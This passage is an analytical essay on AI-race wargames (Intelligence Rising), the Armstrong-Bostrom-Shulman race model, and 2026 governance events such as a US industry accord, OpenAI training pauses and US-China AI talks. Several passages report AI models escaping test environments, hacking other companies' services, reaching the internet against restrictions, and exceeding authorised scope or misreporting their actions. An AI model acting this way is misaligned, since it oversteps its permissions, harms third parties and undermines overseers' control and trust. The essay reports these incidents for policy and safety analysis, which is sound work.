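- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works,
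- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well, and
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Much of this resembles the American side of the games. The companies still decide whether to release a model. Business Standard notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The audit reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four steps requires the company to show them to the government, so it could keep a worrying result from the White House. Crowell & Moring mention a June order that lets the government examine the most advanced models before release, but that scheme is also voluntary.

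Unlike in the usual game, several executives wanted more restraint than the president did. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to an earlier version of the same news story, Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). After companies reported a growing number of incidents of AI agents going rogue, Amodei had called for leading companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk wanted time for safety measures to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

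In the games, too, companies lectured governments about safety, and many then cut corners near the end. The accord's four steps include no public reporting that would let outsiders check whether the real companies are more consistent. Trump refused a slowdown because of competition with China, which is also the main concern of US government players. Because the accord isn't a law, his successor could drop it without asking Congress. Elections often caused this kind of break in the games.

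On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a study from the president's scientific advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

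The outside audits soon drew criticism. Desai (2026) asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors, under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a financial interest in the answer.

The first dates came out of a meeting between the task force and the six companies on 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. If the task force's 120 days run from the adoption of its charter, its report is due in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' deadline for setting their standards.

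## What happens when rivals race without an agreement

Teams agreed to slow down or to build RTAI jointly in only a few of the 43 games. In the others, companies raced each other, states raced through companies, or states raced each other directly.

Companies can start racing without any government wanting them to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when teams made all their research public, the companies almost always began racing. They hired researchers or poached them from each other, and they favoured projects that would increase their research capacity, which speeds up all later work.

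When states rely on companies to race, as they did in most games, they pay for some of the companies' faster progress. Who gets ahead depends partly on which governments get involved. If only the Chinese government is heavily involved, the race is closer than when both governments hold back, although the Chinese side still has to overcome American companies' advantage in talent.

In a direct race, a state has usually taken over the research or tried to. This mostly happens late, so a game can begin as a contest for researchers and customers and end as a contest between two governments. Nobody in the game has the authority to referee between two rival states, as a government can between two of its own companies.

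The kind of race made less difference to the ending than one might expect. In virtually all these games, including those with a hasty last-minute agreement, a dice roll decided the ending. The steps leading to that roll were similar across games, though not every game included all of them.

### Companies leave safety research until last

Companies in a race put most of their researchers into basic research, openly or in secret, because it unlocks the next level of the technology tree sooner. When radically transformative AI (RTAI) is close, they prepare to deploy it while hastily assigning people to whichever safety technologies are still missing and urging other teams to do the same.

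The rules make it tempting to delay safety research, because developing a safety technology takes researchers away from the race now and helps only at the safety roll, which may be hours away. But waiting is risky because research projects can fail. Suppose a team needs two more safety technologies in the last turn and gives each of them three dice. Under the 2019 dice rule, if one success is enough, each project has about a 70 per cent chance, so the team has about a 50 per cent chance of completing both.

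Borrowing someone else's safety research at the last minute may not work either. Some of it stays secret because publishing it could reveal ways to make AI more capable. A team may also overlook published work, lack the skill to use it, or lack the time to adapt it to a system it wasn't designed for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore expect some laboratories and states to be far ahead of others in safety when RTAI arrives. They also say that uncertainty about the state of safety research helps make the last turns of the game unstable.

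### Rivals steal research secrets

Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or secret algorithms was one of the most common events in all the games. Governments spied more than companies, though companies also spied often. Some methods were old-fashioned. In one example, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals who work at Western AI companies. In another, the US government and Microsoft launch a joint cyber operation against a secret Tencent project to develop and deploy RTAI.

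The facilitators were surprised by how often, late in a game, one bloc led in cyber power and the other in AI research. The bloc behind in research could then catch up by stealing, sometimes even after its victims had pooled their cyber power for defence. Players who had worked on research and diplomacy all game often didn't expect this.

A theft during the final turn leaves hardly any time to respond. The blocs may escalate to further attacks or start negotiating. Sometimes nobody reacts and both blocs roll for safety, so the theft has added another deployer. Superior cyber power also ended a few games before anyone had built RTAI.

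Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare a successful theft to Nazi Germany attacking the US mainland in 1944 and seizing Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two centres of the atomic bomb project. Germany could not have done this, but the researchers think an attacker today plausibly could, and arguably would, steal the equivalent over a network. They name poor security as one of the most likely triggers of conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

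The games are better evidence of how much depends on a laboratory's security than of how well a real laboratory would resist a state's hackers. A company can lose in one turn a lead it built over five, and the strategy of any government counting on that lead then fails too. The games can't show how likely this is in reality, because they represent a team's defence with only a score and some dice.

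### The runner-up attacks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI (RTAI). This sounds more common in their preprint, where they write that races often end with the loser taking military action. Neither version includes a count.

The attacker is usually a bloc. In a typical case, China and Tencent learn from published research or spying that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI. They launch a cyber operation to stop the project or, if Alphabet succeeds anyway, to be able to copy the result. Other attacks involve troops and advanced autonomous weapons, and in a few games players have used nuclear weapons.

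If the leader's RTAI would give the leader lasting control, a runner-up outside its alliance may expect to lose its independence, and an attack becomes less likely to work the longer the runner-up waits. The facilitators observed that such players felt justified in attacking when they had no earlier promise that other states would keep their autonomy.

Technical safety research protects everyone against accidents, but it doesn't remove this motive. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts fail at the end because a state that was behind in the race started a conflict to prevent its adversary's values from becoming permanent. Beijing may find an American system that reliably does what Washington wants as alarming as one that nobody controls.

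The facilitators thought that building up armed forces could destabilise a game less than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because states arm in public but develop much of their cyber power in secret. Many players also seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military attack, which would make them quicker to launch one.

Military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It reduced the number of researchers and destroyed data centres and some of the safety research that would have helped at the final roll. It also gave any side that still had a working project a strong reason to deploy quickly, before anyone could be sure what the enemy had left.

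This finding depends on the facilitators' rulings about what a strike destroyed. A facilitator who let a strike eliminate the only dangerous project and nothing else could have produced a counterexample. Still, the ruling that war slows safety research along with everything else seems reasonable, because an attacker would need very good intelligence to hit dangerous projects without also hitting safety research.

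### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Armed force rarely played a major part before the last turns, and when it did, it was usually in Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that AI companies depend on. In about a third of the most recent games, Chinese forces invaded the island and seized TSMC's factories, mainly because of computing power. In other games, China blockaded Taiwan or cut off its chip exports.

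Losing Taiwan's chip factories set American companies back considerably because few other factories could replace them. In some cases China also gained computing power by restarting the seized factories. The facilitators describe Taiwan as important but generally not a "game changer". The chip shortage slowed AI research but didn't stop it. The companies resumed the race with a smaller lead, and the two governments trusted each other less. In one example, the United States responds to a Chinese blockade, and global stability falls even though the two sides contain the escalation.

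If a shortage mainly slows the leader, it could also make a bad ending more likely by bringing more teams to the last step at the same time, though the study doesn't test this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the shortage in their games may have been too mild. They assumed that new TSMC production in Arizona would begin in 2026 or 2027, but by the time they wrote, the expected date was 2028. The new American capacity would also be small compared with Taiwan's.

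### Several teams deploy at once

In the games, more than one team often developed RTAI on the final turn, though people often imagine an AI race with a single winner. This can happen after a team publishes the basic breakthrough or the facilitator announces that an outside laboratory has made it.

Each extra deployer makes a bad ending more likely, because one unsafe system is enough to cause it. If each of *n* systems is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them are safe with probability *pⁿ*. In the earlier illustration, three systems that are each 80 per cent likely to be safe have a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of all being safe. To raise that chance to the 80 per cent of a single deployer, each system would need to be about 93 per cent likely to be safe. These values of *p* are invented, because the study gives no odds for its safety rolls.

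The formula assumes that the three outcomes are independent. If all three companies relied on the same safety method, their systems would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of a good ending would be closer to 80 per cent. But competition may lower *p* itself by giving each company less time, so a world with three deployers could be worse than the formula suggests.

### No team waited

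The study reports that no team in any observed game chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games.

Ignorance of AI safety is an unlikely explanation, because many of the players knew about it beforehand and argued for it in their roles. In almost every game at least one actor championed safety, sometimes starting only halfway through, either from the player's own convictions or as a cynical way to gain soft power.

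A simple calculation suggests why even a worried team might deploy its system. Suppose two rivals are about to deploy systems that are each 80 per cent likely to be safe. If a third team stays out, the chance of a good ending is 64 per cent. If it deploys a similar system, the chance falls to 51 per cent for everyone. But if it stays out, its rivals control the future even when the ending is good. The third team therefore gains by deploying if it values a future its rivals control at less than 80 per cent of one in which it also has a safe system. When the systems are equally safe and independent, this threshold always equals *p*, the probability that the team's own system is safe, however many rivals there are. A team that sees its rivals' success as no better than a disaster would deploy however unlikely its system was to be safe.

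The calculation assumes that a team that waits never catches up. If a team could wait a year and then catch up, it would lose much less by waiting, so the result depends heavily on the belief that the first to deploy will gain a decisive advantage.

In some of the same study's games, teams paused AI development before reaching AGI or the set of separate services so that they could verify safety thoroughly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that this often prevented a catastrophe, though they consider such caution perhaps less realistic.

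These reports are compatible because they concern different moments in the game. Before the breakthrough, a team that pauses loses part of its lead but still has several turns to use the time. At the last step, the team has a working system and may believe that a rival has one too. The players also know that the session is nearly over, and after four hours they may want to see what happens. The practical lesson would be to decide early, before anyone has something to deploy. A count of zero is stronger evidence the more teams faced the choice and the more carefully the facilitators recorded it.

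### A mathematical model of the same race

Long before these games, three researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had described a similar race in equations. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can get ahead by cutting back on safety. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
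- *µ* is the importance of capability. When it is low, a team gains a lot by cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 to 1, and also the probability that its system is safe if it wins.
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own safe system at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe system at 1 − *e*.

The team with the highest capability minus safety level (*c* − *s*) builds the first AI, and only that team's safety level matters. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

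Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both begin at *s* = 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so the expected gain is 0.008. The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. The team therefore benefits from the cut, and its rival has the same reason to make one. Both keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

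With five teams, the same cut raises the chance of winning by just as much. But each team wins one time in five, so the expected loss from the cut falls to 0.002, and teams gain by reducing safety until *s* = 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

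| Teams (*n*) | *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, as does a higher *µ*, which means that capability matters more.

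Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that ignorance is always safest. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead when *e* = 1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3. Whether it is safer for teams to know everything or only about themselves depends on the circumstances. Knowing everything can be safer when enmity and *µ* are low, as in the third row.

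In both the games and the model, competition makes teams neglect safety, and extra competitors and hostility make the neglect worse. The games partly support the model's finding that information can increase the danger. Open research set off races between companies, and runners-up attacked after learning how close the leader was. But the model covers only knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not knowledge of how safe their systems are. It is therefore no argument against safety audits, and the games' facilitators thought that uncertainty about safety made the last turns more dangerous.

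In some ways the games describe a more dangerous race than the model does, because some of their worst events cannot happen in it. In the model, teams cannot steal research or attack competitors, and a second unsafe system does no harm because only the winner's counts. Armstrong and colleagues also stop at *e* = 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so they leave out teams that would prefer the disaster. A government that starts a nuclear war to stop a rival's safe system may be such a team.

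The agreement between Intelligence Rising and the model isn't independent confirmation. The game's designers built its first structured version at the institute that had published the model, and both assume that whoever builds the first very advanced AI gains enormously.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several company decisions in 2026 bear on the no-delay finding. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the leader's behaviour in the model when everyone knows everyone's capabilities, since how cautious the company can be depends on how far ahead it is.

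OpenAI, however, did pause some training. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, along with four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, while smaller runs continued.

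In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the AI systems it was watching, and said that stricter security had delayed its research at great cost. A competitor that skipped these precautions could use that computing power to get ahead, as in the model.

A second pause followed in September, after a model in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how the company then set other AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training environments. They found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*),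 but without internet access for the most advanced models. The outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. This short pause led to useful safety work, much as the earlier pauses did in the games.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's strongest model on a test of professional work.

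So a company under heavy competitive pressure can hold back a model over safety concerns, but the choice in the game's last turn is harder. OpenAI delayed an update by less than two months and had no reason to think this would give a rival permanent control of the future. It also knew of the danger because its agents had already broken into other companies, whereas a team in the game learns whether its system is unsafe only after deploying it. And OpenAI had options between deploying and waiting, such as cutting off internet access or continuing with smaller training runs. The training pauses came well before any final deployment, so they resemble the early pauses that helped in the games more than the choice that every team refused.

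Anthropic's chief executive wants companies to slow down while that is still possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote on 12 September that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access to each company,
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and
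- coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and backed restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit them too. Teams playing companies in the games also urged caution. Outside evaluators would make it easier to see whether real companies act on what they say.

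The governments were less receptive to the proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and China's Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's conditions on China make that suspicion understandable. A country that is behind has little reason to join a slowdown designed to keep its rival ahead.

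In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objected on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want development to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

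## Agreements between rival states: how they arise and break down

The slowdown that Lifland wants would need an agreement between the United States and China, and players of Intelligence Rising have tried to negotiate such agreements since the free-form games. By 2019, Avin and colleagues had run only a few games with fixed teams. They already thought that cooperation on safety, together with some limits on destabilising uses of AI, helped every team and was often necessary for a good outcome. They found such agreements easier to reach when

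- the players leaned towards cooperative strategies anyway,
- cooperation began early in the game and the players then maintained and expanded it, or
- the players recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion or a major accident that had just happened.

A government can't choose cooperative leaders for its rival, but it can start working toward an agreement early. A common threat leads even competitive players to cooperate. Avin and colleagues saw teams excuse earlier spying, sabotage, poaching or tariffs once they needed each other's help. But when the threat is a technology close to completion, it appears late, so governments that wait for a scare before cooperating give up the early start.

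A scare doesn't reliably make players slow down. In almost all of these early games, they put every resource they could spare into more advanced technology, even when they couldn't tell what it would be good for and when earlier advances had already proved risky.

### Early and late agreements

In the later study of 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report few treaties. Races often ended in negotiations on the final turn, especially when players portrayed the American and Chinese leaders realistically. Under time pressure, the two states usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. When they did sign an agreement, one of them often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict within minutes.

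Late deals are weak because the leader is one step from winning and would have to give that up, while the runner-up may have only one turn left in which an attack could work. The negotiators also have only half an hour to settle what everyone must stop doing, who will inspect, and what happens to anyone who cheats. Inspections are the easiest part to postpone, and without them it is easier to cheat.

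In the games, the United States and China typically lead a treaty and the companies support it. When the parties secretly decide whether to comply, usually at least one with significant research capacity chooses to cheat. A treaty to slow the race depends most on the compliance of such parties, since a team with few researchers could break it without much effect.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a good outcome is most likely to come from recognising the size of the problem early, building trust over years and eventually signing treaties with rigorous verification for both states and companies. In the games, pauses before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, which is consistent with this view.

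In an invented game that illustrates the value of an early start, two governments found a joint safety laboratory in the second turn, let each other's inspectors into a few data centres in the third, and sign a limit on research in the fourth. By the time they sign, each has seen the other keep two smaller promises, and the inspectors know the sites. But each step uses one of each government's two policy actions while unemployment or disinformation is reducing global stability. This trade-off probably explains why so few teams get this far.

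A treaty that everyone keeps improves the odds of a good ending, but a dice roll usually still decides the outcome. In the earlier illustration, two rival systems had a 64 per cent chance of both being safe. If the rivals instead built one system together, and the extra time gave it a 90 per cent chance of being safe, that would also be the chance of a good ending.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also favour agreements to share the work of safety research, even though some states and companies would use the results without contributing. A company that gives safety research to a free-riding rival still benefits, since the rival's unsafe system could make the game end badly for everyone.

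However, players who start negotiating in the second turn may be the ones who already wanted to cooperate, so their attitude could explain both the early start and the good ending. The study doesn't compare similar groups that started early and late, and its optimistic assessment is based on "a handful of games".

### How reliable each party has to be

Treaties among four parties can fail often even if each party is fairly reliable, so frequent defection does not necessarily mean that most players are dishonest.

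Suppose each of the four parties cheats with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all four comply is (1 − *q*)⁴, so the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴. This reaches one half when *q* is only about 16 per cent. The following table gives the corresponding figures for other failure rates and for a two-party treaty.

| Treaties with at least one cheat | How often each party cheats, two parties | How often each party cheats, four parties |
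|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 80% | 55% | 33% |

The study gives no rate of defection, so these numbers only illustrate what "usually" could mean. If a Chinese company always does what its government does, as it generally did in the games, a four-team treaty has only three independent parties. Each would then have to cheat about 21 per cent of the time for half of all treaties to break down.

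Parties may also cheat for the same reason. If everyone can see that inspections are weak, for example, several parties will tend to cheat in the same games. In the extreme case, where either all four cheat or none does, each would have to cheat in half of all games to produce the same failure rate. Each party's true rate of cheating in the games could therefore be well above 16 per cent.

Long treaties are harder to keep. If four parties each decide whether to comply in each of three turns, there are twelve chances to cheat. Half of such treaties would fail if each party cheated only about 6 per cent of the time. A six-year pause therefore needs either very reliable parties or a way to repair the agreement after a violation, for instance by letting a cheat return to compliance after extra inspections.

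### When cheating pays

Whether a party cheats should depend partly on its chance of getting caught. Let *G* be its gain from cheating undetected, *L* its loss if inspectors catch it, and *d* the chance that they do. Both *G* and *L* are measured against keeping the treaty. The expected value of cheating is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. This is negative, and so deters a party that cares only about the expected result, when

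*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching a cheat. If the loss is three times the gain, 25 per cent is enough. The table adds some complications, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | *G* | *L* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | 30 | 90 | over 25% |
| Penalty equal to the gain | 30 | 30 | over 50% |
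| As above, but a caught cheat keeps half its gain | 30 | 30 | over 67% |
| Penalty equal to the gain, but compliance has an expected cost of 15 because others may cheat | 30 | 30 | over 75% |
| The cheat is beyond punishment | 30 | 0 | no chance is high enough |

The third row describes a company that has to stop a secret project but keeps what its researchers learned from it. The fourth row describes a government that would rather keep the treaty but doesn't expect its rival to, and assumes that the government could avoid the loss of 15 by cheating as well. Trust built over years can help here, because a party that is less afraid of its rival can be kept honest with less inspection.

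The rule fails in the last row. If a company secretly finishes RTAI during a pause and its government gains a decisive advantage, other states can no longer impose sanctions that hurt, and a government caught cheating at this stage keeps everything it gained. So only detection before deployment counts. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of eventually finding a secret project, but half of their discoveries would come after deployment, the useful chance of detection is 45 per cent, which isn't enough to deter cheating even when the penalty equals the gain.

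Parties race because they believe the first to deploy RTAI will gain a decisive advantage. This belief also makes the race hard to stop by treaty, because a party that holds it sees more to gain from cheating and expects no penalty if it succeeds. If the leader's advantage turned out to be modest or temporary, ordinary penalties could deter cheating.

The rules of Intelligence Rising make *G* large. The game isn't quite zero-sum, because all four teams can lose together, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it implicitly zero-sum, and they expect deception in games where one side's gain is another's loss. No team wins by keeping a treaty, so a player who wants to win has a reason to cheat. A real president might feel that reason less strongly, because a president also wants to avoid a war and govern a prosperous country.

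### Guarantees of autonomy after RTAI

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the best outcomes often require opposing states to promise that each will keep its autonomy and values, whoever builds RTAI first. They consider this guarantee critical when one RTAI system comes to dominate all others. A treaty that limits research doesn't settle what will happen to the runner-up once somebody has RTAI, whereas a runner-up that believed the promise would have less reason to attack.

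Running the games over the years made the facilitators more accepting of the idea that China might win the race, especially under an agreement that protected Western states. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. But participants playing the Chinese government tended to take safety seriously, and the facilitators considered losing the race while keeping one's autonomy far better than a global catastrophe.

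In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a believable guarantee that losing teams will survive would lower enmity, because each team would mind a rival's victory less. Lower enmity would in turn reduce the chance of disaster.

Even agreeing on the promise would be difficult. Leaders on both sides would have to accept that a form of government they oppose could last indefinitely. They would also have to decide whose autonomy they were guaranteeing, because a promise to respect every state's borders doesn't help much if the parties disagree about which territories are states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Taiwan, the two Koreas and Russia's attempts to annex other states as conflicts that might complicate such a guarantee.

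How much autonomy a state should keep is just as uncertain. In the study's example, China promises that if it develops RTAI first, Western states may still develop their own, perhaps with some restrictions. If China later found this promise too burdensome and broke it, the West would have to rely on Chinese systems, which might follow the Chinese government's principles on censorship and surveillance. The same problem would arise in reverse if the United States won. But allowing a second RTAI adds another risk of an unsafe system, unless the winner shares safety methods that work for both.

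Sanctions, courts and armies might fail to hold the winner to its promise once it has a decisive advantage, which puts it in the same position as the cheat in the last row of the table. Even if the winner was sincere when it signed, its leaders could change their minds or be replaced.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose enforcing part of the agreement before anyone wins the race. The parties would develop technical measures that make the agreement binding, build them into their AI systems, and monitor each other's development work to verify that this had been done. They admit that rival states have never cooperated so closely on their most sensitive national security technology, and they describe agreements of this kind as understudied.

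The advantage of this approach is that the crucial check happens while the other side can still respond. If a state refuses to let inspectors see whether the measures are in place, its rival has a warning before deployment. However, the approach could fail if the winner retrained or replaced the system after the inspectors left. It also depends on a constraint that survives in a system more capable than its designers, and building one would require solving much of the AI safety problem.

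Rivals could also try to keep anyone from getting so far ahead, for instance by building RTAI in a joint project with staff from both countries at every site. Neither side would then have to trust a promise about the distant future, but each would have to give up hope of winning alone. The games' final turns suggest that states will accept this more easily while neither is close to winning.

### Checking a limit on computing power

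Checking how much computing power a country uses to train AI is easier than checking what a finished system will do. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a few researchers with a new idea.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of that size takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, so a violator who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as a small town, which would make the site fairly easy to notice.

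But a state that cheats slowly can use fewer chips. About 4,000 would be enough over two years, the length of one turn in the game, and they would use less than 6 megawatts. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same capability to a third, about 1,300 chips would be enough. A fixed limit therefore becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and a long-lasting treaty would need a procedure for lowering it.

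Governments can use some methods to check a rival's compliance with an agreement without its permission. Satellites can photograph data centres and their power lines, analysts can compare chip sales with declared stocks, and intelligence services can recruit people who work on secret projects. These methods are available now and work best for monitoring large, concentrated sites.

Inspectors with access could count chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and read electricity meters, all without new technology. Finding out what the chips have been used for is much harder, because the same machines can train a new model or serve an existing one to customers, and a company won't want a rival state's inspectors to read its code. Monitoring devices could in principle report the type of work without revealing its content. But both sides would have to trust that the devices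 couldn't be fooled and weren't being used to spy, and designing and testing them to that standard would take time.

Several imperfect checks can be effective in combination. If satellites, chip records and whistleblowers each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent. A state that knows about all three would look for a way to evade them all at once, such as buying smuggled chips and spreading them over many small sites with loyal staff, which would lower the combined chance.

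Chinese organisations can also rent computing power in overseas data centres without moving any chips across borders. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in these centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States imposed this rule to slow China down, but a treaty would face the same loophole. Inspectors who counted every chip in China and the United States would miss a training run on rented machines in a third country, so the treaty would need the cooperation of cloud companies and the states that host them.

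None of these methods can verify an autonomy guarantee. They might give several months' warning that a rival is training a banned system, which is useful only if the other parties have already decided how to respond.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have not announced any limit on AI research, but they are discussing the risks. China's commerce ministry said that in September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism they use for trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

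Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed at a summit in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to the White House's announcement (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to call the subject AI.

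The channel addresses a danger that players of Intelligence Rising would recognise. If an AI agent from one country broke into infrastructure in the other, the victim might mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the break-in wasn't deliberate. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and, according to Australia, a government health data portal.

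It was less clear when anyone would use the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion with the help of AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Several specialists suggested answers in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.
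- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She wanted incidents affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

A government has a good reason to report an accident that has already crossed the border, because staying silent could make it look guilty. It has much less reason to report one inside its own laboratories, because the report would reveal a security failure and perhaps a new capability. A channel for reporting accidents may therefore work well for stray agents but badly for the secret projects that break treaties in the games.

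On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them would be closer to the early safety cooperation that helped in some games, and would let technical staff on the two sides get to know each other without requiring either government to give up its lead.

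Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all of AI's military decisions and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, reporting that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Outsiders would find compliance very difficult to check, because the same weapon could operate with or without a person's approval.

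Compared with the conditions in the games, the two countries face a common threat and have at least started talking before anyone has RTAI, but trust is scarcer. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States introduced its new chip restrictions, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted these restrictions among the threats to a fragile détente. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

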